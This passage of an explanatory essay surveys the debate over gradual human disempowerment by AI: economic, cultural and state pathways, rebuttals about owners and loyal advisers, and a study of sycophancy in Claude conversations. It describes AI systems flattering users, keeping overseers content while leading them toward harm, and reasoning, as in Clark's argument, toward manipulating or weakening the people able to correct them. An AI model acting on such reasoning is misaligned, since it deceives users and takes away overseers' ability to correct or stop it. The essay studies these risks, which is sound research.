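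These figures describe a starting point, not a decline. They also don't show that people's spending must fall as far as wages do, because part of the other 40% of GDP already reaches people as profits, rent and interest. If wages fell to nothing, people could keep buying things as long as they owned the machines, and one of the main objections to the whole argument is based on this.

For each area, Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may live at least as well as they do now, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the ability to meet their needs or run their own lives.

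| | What ties it to people now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People earn, spend and invest | People stay well off, but most production and most decisions have little to do with them | People cannot afford food, land or energy |
| Culture | Ideas need human minds in order to spread | Human art and customs flourish at the margins of a culture that AI systems mostly produce | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it works against them |
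| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change little | The state treats people as a risk and excludes them from decisions |

### The economy

Firms hand work to AI systems for the same competitive reasons as in the production web. Kulveit and colleagues describe further pressures. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for software. Once a job looks likely to disappear, employers and young people stop investing in the skills it requires, which makes it easier for software to outperform human workers.

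The paper illustrates the transition with a simple model inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Wages rise at first, while some tasks still need people, and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If the model is right, people watching wages for an early warning would see them rise for much of the transition.

An AI system needs only a task objective to do all of this. The same is true when firms let AI systems choose suppliers, staff and investments, because a system can make those choices well without having any goal beyond the firm's results.

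The end of the process may require AI systems with more than task objectives. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that spends almost everything on AI operations, such as vast computing centres that run calculations for "human-irrelevant goals". A firm instructed to grow might pay for those calculations, in which case the AI systems would still need only task objectives. But the buyer might instead be an AI system that holds property and spends it on its own ends, and such a system would have something like a lasting final aim. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some systems may "effectively own themselves", but they don't explain what such systems would spend their money on.

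In the absolute version of gradual disempowerment, users of AI outbid everyone else for land, energy and raw materials. Firms stop maintaining supply chains that only people need, although entertainment may be cheaper than ever. This partly explains how well-compensated former workers could become too poor to buy food, which the production web scenario leaves unexplained. Here they become poor because they have lost their wages and their government has less reason to help them. This requires only that the AI systems be indifferent to who goes without necessities.

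### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution, in which people copy some beliefs, customs and works of art more than others. Many harmful beliefs spread this way, but the damage has been limited because a belief that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. If AI systems can also write, recommend and absorb culture, a belief could ruin its human followers and still survive.

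A small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes threatening persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, can now fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The persona has done little harm, but it spread because people found it interesting and models could easily reproduce it, and no AI system needed the goal of spreading it. Competitive markets lower costs through the same kind of selection.

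AI systems are likely to enter culture by offering things people want, such as patience, affection and stories written to their taste. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce remarkable work while their cultures have little influence in the states around them.

In the more extreme outcome, AI-made content exploits human weaknesses so effectively that it directs people's energy "towards goals useful to the AI systems". This wording suggests that the systems benefit from that energy, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A company that earns money from attention could instruct its software to keep people watching, and they would be just as captive even though the software had no use for their energy.

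### The state

Governments need their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the administration. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need did much to make states more inclusive, since a government that wants a skilled workforce and a willing army has reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. The need is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, which collect little tax. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of important people. Yet even these states have needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

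AI systems could replace soldiers and police as well as taxpayers. Replacing soldiers and police mainly requires obedience. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments would find well-controlled AI systems attractive partly because such systems would not take bribes, build up rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience. A government might even see indifference to people, which was a weakness of the software in the economy, as its main advantage. A system with no aims of its own would therefore remove the human check on government more completely than one with a firm sense of right and wrong.

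Changes to the law are less noticeable. Politicians ask AI systems what to enact, how to word it and what existing law means, until the law becomes so complicated that citizens can't use it without an AI system of their own. The systems that draft these laws may produce a lot of them, but they only need to produce laws that work.

A state that pursued its own survival against its whole population would require more of its AI systems, which would have to act against nearly everyone, including the officials nominally in command. The systems need not share the state's aim, because on List's theory of group agency a state can have aims that its members don't share. Either somebody orders the systems to act this way, which makes that person a plotter of sorts, or they infer the orders from a broad instruction such as "protect the continuity of government". If they infer the orders and then resist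 correction, they begin to resemble the systems in the classic takeover stories.

### Harmful incentives, followed harder

Some institutions already reward people for doing harm. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which for decades used their money to influence governments and public attitudes. Their fourth claim is that AI systems would respond to such rewards more effectively than people do.

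One reason would be skill. Suppose a company makes money from customers who forget to cancel their subscriptions. A human designer might make the cancellation page slightly awkward. Software that tested ten thousand versions of the page could find one that almost nobody managed to complete. The other would be a lack of scruples. A human designer might refuse the job, do it badly on purpose or tell a journalist about it, whereas the software might do none of these.

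In both cases the software's task is to reduce cancellations, and it has no interest in power. Its scruples matter more to the argument than its skill, because a very skilful system that cared about customers would find the worst page and decline to use it. The fourth claim therefore requires systems that don't care about the people affected, or that care but obey anyway.

This assumes something about the systems' motives, but it requires very little consistency. A thousand systems could each raise a different company's income in a different way, forget everything at the end of the day, and still together move the economy in a bad direction, provided that none of them held back.

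### How a failure in one area spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the three areas can spread harm as well as correct it. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but a company can also use its profits to lobby a government, and a government can use its control of information to justify taking people's property.

Fixing a problem in one area can also create a weakness in another. If wages disappear and the state supports everybody, people come to depend on the state just when it no longer needs their taxes. The economy may look healthy again, but only while the government is willing to keep paying. Similarly, a government with enough power to protect its citizens from manipulative AI content could also use that power to control what they read.

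AI systems could speed this up by finding better ways to turn money into political influence, but they would not have to start it. The present-day examples that Kulveit and colleagues give are all people and institutions: AI companies that resist regulation to protect future profits, governments that compete over research, and people who want less stigma attached to romantic relationships with AI.

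In the discussion below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his long response to the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson asked why three areas that reinforce each other and start out fairly well aligned wouldn't keep each other aligned. Feedback makes a change larger whichever direction it takes, so it can't explain the direction. The explanation has to come from the third claim, that people become less necessary in all three areas at about the same time. Davidson was replying to one of the paper's authors, whose main concern was that people would come to believe it was good to hand as much power as possible to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson accepted that this could happen through ordinary economic competition, but thought it was better described as pressure to hand power to misaligned AI.

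### If people own the machines

Davidson's main economic objection is that people have sources of income other than wages. Even if nobody can earn a living from work, some people will still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems receive no wages, all the income from their work goes to their human owners. If they do receive wages, competition between easily copied systems may push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give it to people.

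On this view, a few people become extremely rich and most people lose their economic influence. Davidson thinks this concentration of power is a serious risk, but it differs from a future in which no human has any control, because a few people keep it.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that it would be hard to own a representative share of an economy that was changing so quickly. The paper mentions the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Kulveit also pointed out that property rights exist only because states enforce them, so an owner who can no longer earn a wage depends heavily on the state's goodwill. People may also own something in name only. The British tax authority still collects revenue on behalf of the monarch, who has almost no say over the money, though monarchs in the thirteenth century had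 a good deal.

Davidson was not persuaded, arguing that people could have AI systems invest for them, much as they now use venture capitalists, and that property already depends entirely on the state. A participant who answered on Kulveit's behalf said that losing property would have different consequences, since a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The participant also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another reader objected that AI systems would probably face the same legal barriers.

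The example of the aristocrats is weaker than it seems, because the people who overtook them were also human. Their decline supports the claim that today's owners may lose out to new ones, which is compatible with power concentration. The tax example fits Kulveit's argument better because it separates the name on the account from control over the money. But another commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost the throne. If AI systems replaced human owners that way, it would look more like a conventional takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

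AI systems would need to serve something other than their owners' wishes for every owner to lose control without a fight. Kulveit expects the systems inside a large institution to be loyal to the institution, and thinks many presidents and chief executives serve the organisations they supposedly run. Such systems could work entirely from task objectives. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't notice and change the objectives. That question leads to a separate dispute over whether honest AI advisers would warn them in time.

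People also disagree about whether AI systems could grow rich themselves. A commenter compared Davidson's point about low AI wages to an argument that companies can never grow because competition uses up all their revenue. Some companies do earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage, and some AI systems might do the same. An AI business could also disguise its own consumption as a business expense, which would make it hard to tax. But a system that consumes for its own sake must have preferences that last long enough for it to accumulate wealth. So in this version of the argument, the systems need goals that outlast a task, although they don't need to plan to control humanity.

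### People who fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people would resist all this. Jedlička also criticises a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. Jedlička argues that in both scenarios, feedback always makes the danger worse and nothing counteracts it.

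People have often resisted technology that threatened their work. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks workers threatened by AI may organise better than the Luddites did, because many of them are highly skilled. "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on AI, could come into conflict with people who have lost work or independence to it.

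Jedlička also doubts that every country would slide in the same direction at the same speed. The European Union's social protections could soften the loss of jobs, and the Chinese Communist Party could control how firms deploy AI. People might even act before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that happens because people expect very advanced AI and that then changes how AI develops. For example, a forecast could frighten people enough that they prevent what it predicts.

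Kulveit and colleagues do address resistance in part. They argue that strikes, protests and revolutions protect people now, but that AI would weaken these protections. Employers would not have to give in to strikers whom software could replace, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began. They also say that countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence might fall behind countries that did not.

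Whether resistance succeeds therefore depends largely on timing. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them, so their strike is evidence about a period when implicit alignment still works. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites' revolt were short-lived, that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. The objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed.

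What gradual disempowerment requires of AI systems depends on whether people resist. If nobody resists, software that does ordinary jobs well may be enough. If people resist in large numbers, somebody has to defeat them. AI systems could do so on the orders of a government or of the people who profit from AI, and would then only need to obey. Without such orders, they would have to oppose people on their own initiative, which would make the scenario much more like one with a plotter.

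### What researchers have measured

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Loss of control is passive when people leave important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee meaningfully, or that people have too little incentive to oversee, and active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Most of gradual disempowerment is passive, though the case of a state turning against its own population may count as active.

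Researchers have paid more attention to active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) keeps the same distinction and lists competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions among the causes of passive loss. It reviews the evidence only for systems that seek power, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That is reasonable for a single system, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a society that can't recover because people no longer have the money, votes or skills to change it.

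In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of ordinary AI use so far, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment in individuals, which occurs when someone has false beliefs, makes value judgments that are not really their own or acts against their values. They mostly measured the potential for this, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values. A Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest from none to severe.

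Anthropic calls a case severe when the assistant's influence is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the person's judgment. The most common form of severe potential, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

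Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some of this potential had been realized. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have done something inconsistent with their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice don't return to the same conversation to say so.

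Claude did not need a hidden aim to have these effects. Distorted beliefs most often came from flattery. Users asked Claude to confirm a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, it agreed enthusiastically, and they built on the answer. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. Developers who trained an assistant on such ratings alone could encourage this behaviour without meaning to.

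Sharma and colleagues tested a milder version of that worry using a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used the model to choose among Claude's responses. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so this training signal neither strongly encouraged them nor reliably discouraged them.

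The evidence of a trend is less clear. In more than half a million conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. But people who leave ratings are not typical users, and over the year they may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or had fewer basic errors to complain about as the models improved. The automated ratings of disempowerment potential are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rating, but that is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale.

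None of this measures how much influence people have over an economy or a government. People can have a lot of influence or very little, whether or not they see the world accurately. Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study acknowledges that the society-wide process could happen with or without much disempowerment of this personal kind. It suggests one possible connection, which is that people who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, even if the work they produce reflects their values less well. Testing this would require following the same people and their work over time, but the study looked only at separate conversations.

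Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Data on labour's share of GDP are already available, and a steep fall would be an important warning. But that share would fall both in Davidson's future, where a few owners control everything, and in one where nobody is in control. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to find out whether the owners could still change what their AI systems were doing.

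## Would AI systems that serve their owners prevent the outcome?

Before Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't notice their AI systems drifting and correct them, other researchers had put much the same question to Critch in 2021, in the discussion below his post on the production web. They reasoned that AI systems capable of running an economy could also see where it was heading, and that a system that served its owner would warn its owner. Neither the owners nor the officials who govern them want to die, and a few governments and companies hold most of the power, so they could reach an agreement and enforce it. If all this is right, single-system alignment, in which each AI system does what its own user or owner wants, is enough to prevent the catastrophe. A story that still ends in catastrophe must then include misaligned systems, even if the storyteller never mentions them.

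Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought that the management assistants and DAOs in Critch's story were plainly not pursuing their owners' goals, so the failure was an ordinary case of misalignment. Kosoy accepted that AI systems loyal to different people could produce a result that none of those people liked, but argued that an owner could ask a loyal system that was bad at cooperating to design a better one. The system would also have a reason to make itself more cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its counterparts would do the same. Kosoy found it plausible that aligning individual systems would also solve the problem of cooperation between them, but thought this needed more research.

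Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why the automated chief executive in the story doesn't explain what is going on when the board members begin to worry. The approaching disaster would defeat its purpose of benefiting the shareholders, so it should want the board's help. He also asked why, when water and farmland run short, it doesn't work as hard to secure them as it worked to secure electricity and building sites.

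Critch answered that the board would already have told the system to stop checking in, because the meetings slowed the company down. The system might warn that its decisions would drift further from what the board wanted, and the board would tell it to go ahead. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board content while leading it towards death is a central example of misalignment. They were partly disagreeing about degrees of alignment. Christiano's argument seems stronger, since a board that no longer wants to discuss every contract would presumably still want to discuss a risk of human extinction.

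Carl Shulman, who has written widely on advanced AI, argued that governments could prevent the outcome. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. He argued that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and that they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers did not blatantly lie, their leaders would learn that unregulated AI havens could kill everyone, including themselves. They could then force a slowdown and accept large losses from it while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman thought that reasonably effective alignment of individual systems would remove most of the risk.

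In 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Kulveit and colleagues with a version of the argument that relies less on agreement. He expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and to reject any that would leave all humans powerless. A shareholder who wants to stay powerful will vote against those options, and Greenblatt thinks such selfishness is enough to keep some humans in control, even if nobody coordinates. His version requires alignment to be cheap, because an owner who had to give up a lot of profit for a loyal system might settle for a less loyal one.

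Greenblatt's conclusion is also narrow. He considers it quite plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during a very rapid AI transition, even without misaligned AI, but he denies that this would take power away from every human.

### Roger's three conditions

Fabien Roger, also a safety researcher, commented on the same paper that he expected either power concentration among humans or straightforward misalignment, rather than a world in which no human has any power. He named three properties of the present world that he expected to last and that make such a world less likely:

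1. *Baseline alignment.* Developers who want to stop AI systems from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements can do so easily.
2. *No strong AI rights before full alignment.* No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems human-like rights, especially strong property rights, before people are fairly confident that the systems share human values.
3. *No hot global war.* People do not face a situation in which a war that might destroy humanity, or consume all its resources forever, looks like a good idea.

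Roger was not very confident in the first. He put the chance that AI systems able to replace humans would scheme at perhaps 20%, and the chance that they would seriously lie or tamper without scheming, despite some effort to prevent it, at perhaps another 10%. Some systems would lie anyway, as companies sometimes do, but he thought people could use other AI systems to police them.

As long as the conditions hold, owners know what their systems are doing and can redirect them. Politicians also have an easy way to win votes. Roger imagined a campaign pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. He could not see how a society could reach that point without someone, such as shareholders, taxpayers or corrupt politicians, getting rich and deciding what to buy. He asked for a story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible and power ended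 up with AI systems whose values no human endorsed.

One of the paper's authors replied that people could lose a lot of influence without any of the three conditions fully breaking down. Businesses can do harm by pushing hard for a result without outright lying. AI systems may make the important decisions without having legal rights. A chief executive who notices the company doing harm can close a department, but that doesn't stop competitors from causing the same harm. Another reader added that an AI system would not need property rights if a willing human lent it a bank account and a legal identity.

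These replies help explain how honest systems could take part in something harmful, but they leave Roger's question about the money largely unanswered. The person who lends the bank account presumably wants something in return. The author expected the condition on AI rights to fail first, and it is the one that people could abandon without deceit, if they came to think that AI systems deserved property. Roger conceded that he might be assuming his conclusion by ruling out a global war.

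### Seeing it coming

An AI system could be very good at its job and still be bad at predicting where everyone's combined work would lead. One participant in the 2021 discussion rewrote Critch's flash war on that assumption. In this version, officials hand over military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are excellent strategists. The systems are trying to help, so they openly tell the officials that they have committed to automatic retaliation and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy. Then something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for people to intervene.

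Shulman doubted that governments would irreversibly hand such powers to systems so bad at using them. He expected that AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction would forecast the risk of war reasonably well. The participant answered that officials who had seen AI systems outperform people in many other fields might assume the systems would do so in this one too, and that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

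Foresight is less of a problem in the slow scenarios. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would understand the process much better once it had started, and could use powerful AI to respond to it. Davidson takes this as a reason to postpone most of the work. The adviser wouldn't have to discover the danger, because Critch and Kulveit have already published descriptions of it. It would only have to recognise that events matched those descriptions.

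Some AI systems might still fail to give their owners adequate warning. A reader of Kulveit and colleagues suggested that developers will train systems for profitable abilities, which may not include working on problems that are hard to learn from training data. Gradual disempowerment could be one of those problems, so a warning about it might be late or vague. Even a system with this weakness, though, would probably detect that its owner was running out of food.

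### Whose adviser?

Whether loyal AI advisers would prevent the outcome depends on whom they serve. Greenblatt accepts that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI system to some organisation's mission. But he expects the people who control organisations to be too shrewd to do this, since they would be giving up their own power.

Kulveit doubts that leaders have such a clear choice, because he thinks they serve their institutions in exchange for status and money, mostly without being aware of it. He also doubts that anybody is seriously trying to align today's AI systems to individual people. David Duvenaud raised a similar doubt in an interview with Robert Wiblin, using Kulveit's example of kings who became figureheads. Greenblatt's shareholders would at least have an advantage over those kings if their advisers told them at each step what they were about to lose.

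Kulveit imagined a conversation with such an adviser. A user asks about the danger, and the system confirms that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government would help. It says it can't explain how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and AI systems loyal to the government are monitoring it. It offers advice on mental health instead. So an adviser may describe the problem honestly without helping to solve it. That is a serious obstacle for an ordinary citizen, but less of one for a president who has the authority to order the reform.

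Honest advisers might also be hard to buy. Davidson tried to construct the best case for disempowerment in a world where developers know how to align AI, and the resulting scenario depends on what customers prefer. In it, people like AI systems that flatter them and their political side, and truthful systems make the companies that sell them look bad. Companies therefore stop offering truthful systems but don't want to admit this even internally, so their own staff and owners also lose access to honest advice. Governments similarly choose systems that justify what they are already doing. The first step, that customers prefer flattery, is realistic enough given the user ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied.

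Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't think it was a large risk. Customers can check many of an AI system's answers, so developers have to make those answers truthful, and the system may then be truthful in its other answers too. Employees have strong reasons to want the truth, and a company could keep an honest model for internal use. That model would do little for customers, but it would make it harder to explain how the company's leaders could lose power without knowing it.

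### When people would rather not know

An AI system that flatters a user who wants flattery is doing what the user wants. The researcher Steven Byrnes proposed, half seriously, a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI system that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not supply the wisdom they lack. Some people don't want to upset the status quo, question their religion or think too hard about a certain subject. An obedient AI system would respect those wishes, even if the person ended up miserable or dead.

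If Byrnes is right, a bad ending doesn't prove that the AI system was misaligned, though he thought Christiano sometimes assumed it did. The problem is that people want conflicting things. Suppose a factory pays good wages but will poison a town's wells in thirty years. An adviser that talks mostly about the wages will find that the town wants to keep the factory, while one that talks mostly about the wells will find that it doesn't. Both could claim to be following the town's preferences.

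An obvious remedy would be for the adviser to give more weight to preferences that people would endorse on reflection, such as staying alive. Byrnes thought that this could be good, but that it would then depend on the wisdom of the developers, who would have to decide which preferences count. Developers may not be wise either, and they would have to answer difficult philosophical questions. The system would also be designed to change people's minds, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them in control. Byrnes argued both sides and did not reach a firm conclusion.

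Kulveit was more worried about what happens when AI systems try to work out what people with conflicting values really want. If a system starts with inconsistent values and keeps refining them, with more capable systems taking over the work, he thought the values could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He recalled a book review in which Scott Alexander declined to reason this way with a moral philosopher, for fear of being led to conclude that seagulls should peck his eyes out. AI systems would be better at this kind of argument than the philosopher. Kulveit admitted that existing systems already do a lot of this extrapolation and that the results sometimes look surprisingly sane.

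Another commenter suggested telling AI systems not to extrapolate anyone's values to a conclusion that involves torturing or killing them. That would probably work in the seagull case, but it would help less against a long series of small concessions, none of which is about death.

Perhaps not everyone needs to take good advice. Christiano had argued that people who care little about the distant future would lose some influence over it once, rather than keep losing it. One reader applied this point to advice, arguing that if only 1% of people took good advice, humanity might have a hundredth as much control over the future but would not lose control altogether. This works as an objection to total disempowerment, though it isn't very comforting. Davidson notes that the few who wanted the truth might also be outvoted on what to do with everything else.

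Self-preservation gives owners less reason to act if nobody expects to die. In one of Davidson's scenarios, the people in charge remain safe while AI systems use nearly all of the future's resources for things of no value to any human. These people have only weak selfish reasons to stop this. Davidson also considers whether people might accept a 5% rise in status over the next twenty years in return for a 1% higher chance of doom afterwards. He suspects that most would refuse, because the prospect of very long and pleasant lives would make them more cautious.

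A reader of Kulveit and colleagues compared the situation to climate change, where governments have detailed expert warnings and still do too little. Roger thought this was too gloomy about the climate. Shulman had already rejected the comparison in 2021, because he thought leaders facing imminent annihilation would behave as they do about nuclear war. Shulman's argument fits a sudden catastrophe better than a gradual one, because owners have less reason to act promptly on a warning of slow decline, even though their AI advisers have more time to notice it.

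### A system that aims at people's welfare

If obedient systems repeat their owners' mistakes, developers might prefer systems that aim directly at human welfare. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that such a system could still have a reason to weaken people's power to overrule it.

The argument starts with a system that has some goal and needs time to achieve it. Let *X\** be how much of the goal it expects to achieve if nobody interferes, *v* the likelihood that people will use their power to stop or redirect it, and *L* the average loss to the goal if they do. The system can expect to achieve *X\** − *vL*. Anything that lowers *v* without setting the goal back too much in other ways raises this amount, so the system has an incentive to lower *v* even if it neither dislikes people nor values power for its own sake.

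If a system's goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, killing everyone might be one way to lower *v*. A system with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would defeat that goal by killing people, but it could still lower *v* by making itself so useful that nobody dared to switch it off, or by influencing the people with the authority to do so. Clark considers this kind of paternalism coherent. In the extreme case, people would keep a legal right to overrule the system but never use it.

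Manipulating overseers does them some harm, and a system that cares about welfare has to count that harm. Clark's main contribution is to work out how much it would count. Suppose a system serves eight billion people, and 8,000 engineers and regulators have the power to overrule it. Even if manipulation destroyed the entire welfare of all 8,000, the total would fall by only about one part in a million. If controlling them would let the system achieve more than an extra millionth of its goal, the calculation favours manipulation. (These numbers are only an illustration. Clark deliberately avoids giving any, because nobody has a good basis for choosing them.)

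The calculation depends on three assumptions: the system adds up welfare person by person, only the manipulated overseers are harmed, and the system counts no benefit from being corrected. Changing any of them may change the result. A system that treats manipulation as forbidden, rather than as a harm to weigh against benefits, won't manipulate even one overseer. On some theories of welfare, such as Martha Nussbaum's, control over one's environment is part of living well, so a system that nobody can hold to account makes everyone worse off. The harm then grows with the population and is no longer negligible.

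Clark considers the third assumption the most important. A system that is unsure of its goal, or expects people to catch its mistakes, has a good reason to keep its overseers independent. If the overseers rarely want to intervene, even a fully confident system may gain too little from manipulating them to justify the effort.

As Clark acknowledges, it is an open question how many real systems would be this sure of themselves. Such a system would need a lasting final aim, complete confidence in its own judgement and a plan for dealing with its overseers. That makes it more like the single plotter of the classic stories than like anything in version 1a of the production web. The argument applies to the remedy Byrnes considered, in which developers build a system meant to be wiser than its users, but not to the kind of system Kosoy and Christiano had in mind, which serves an owner who wants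 to stay in control.

A corrigible system, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off, might avoid this problem. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people will keep handing over power voluntarily until AI systems control the future, even if developers align each system to its user. One commenter replied that corrigibility would solve exactly this sort of problem. The commenter used "corrigible" to describe a system that is an extension of its user, more like prosthetic legs than a sedan chair carried by other people, but admitted that corrigibility was still a concept and a long way from a technical plan.

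A system like that would have no separate goal for people to threaten, so it would have no reason of its own to weaken their control. But it would bring back the problem Byrnes described, because it would follow its user's decisions, just as prosthetic legs go wherever their wearer decides to go. If people were determined not to think about the long term, a corrigible system could make that easier.

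### Agreement in time

Even people who listened to good advice might need others to act with them. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that fully aligned personal representatives would not necessarily solve collective problems, though he was not certain. He thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent at the same time. Countries in an arms race might use brilliant AI diplomats to end it, or the diplomats might invent new ways of threatening each other.

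The author also offered an analogy in which monkeys own a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely plead their case, while other humans care only about their own growth. The representatives can see what is happening, but they become a small and powerless group. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent. The humans who ruin the monkeys do not serve any monkey. If those humans stand for AI systems or organisations that do not serve any person, the analogy includes the kind of misalignment that Kosoy and Christiano said such stories require.

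Critch agreed that if everyone takes part in an arrangement that everyone thinks is bad, they have failed to bargain. He said he should have made this clearer in the production web story. He doubted that rivals would reach an agreement in time without significant new research on how companies and countries that rely on AI can cooperate. Each board would want the others to slow down too, and antitrust law might prevent them from agreeing to slow down together.

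Shulman thought the great powers would probably do better, but he wasn't certain. He granted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even if both had aligned advisers. The leading powers could also lose their ability to impose a settlement if they didn't act before AI allowed small countries or companies to match them.

Davidson is more optimistic, because only a few countries and companies are in the lead, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI can help them negotiate. As a last resort, he suggests, the leaders could retreat to a bunker while their AI systems compete above ground, then come out and take control of whatever the systems have won. That plan works only if the systems stay loyal while nobody is supervising them.

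Timing may be a bigger problem than the number of parties. Shulman expected the most important coordination failures to occur earlier, among the people developing AI, and thought competition was the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. If so, honest advisers could arrive too late, because governments and companies would have to cooperate to get them and would have to do so without their help. Critch's emphasis on competition would then be compatible with the claim that the final disaster requires misaligned systems.

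### Davidson's fork

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. He can imagine developers solving alignment and all humans still losing power, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He made this guess in rough notes after a couple of days with the paper.

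Kulveit replied that it depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad, he thinks Davidson is wrong and aligned systems could still disempower everyone. He would agree with Davidson if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection, or solving AI safety altogether. Davidson's claim would then be nearly true by definition, since a system that helped disempower humanity would not count as aligned.

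The disagreement goes beyond definitions. Davidson accepted Kulveit's weaker definition for the sake of argument and still said that systems meeting it would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He was less sure about systems that resolved conflicts badly and hid it. Kulveit expects developers to approve each step of a process that eventually leaves them powerless too, while Davidson expects them to find out and stop it. There are no observed cases yet against which to test either prediction.

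For most people, it may not matter much which of them is right. Davidson finds the argument much more persuasive as an account of how most humans could lose power while a few owners and developers keep it. Those at the top could let markets and cultural change run their course, without staging a coup. AI systems that served their owners perfectly would not prevent this and might speed it up. Greenblatt, who thinks the people in control could cheaply keep everyone else alive, added that he didn't think "the typical person should find this reassuring".

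Another reader put the chance of gradual disempowerment or something close to it at about 40%, compared with perhaps 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI systems after precautions. The 40% includes extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, which Davidson counts separately. This estimate and Davidson's could both be right if nearly all of the 40% consists of futures in which a few people remain in charge.

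## How much misalignment the scenarios need

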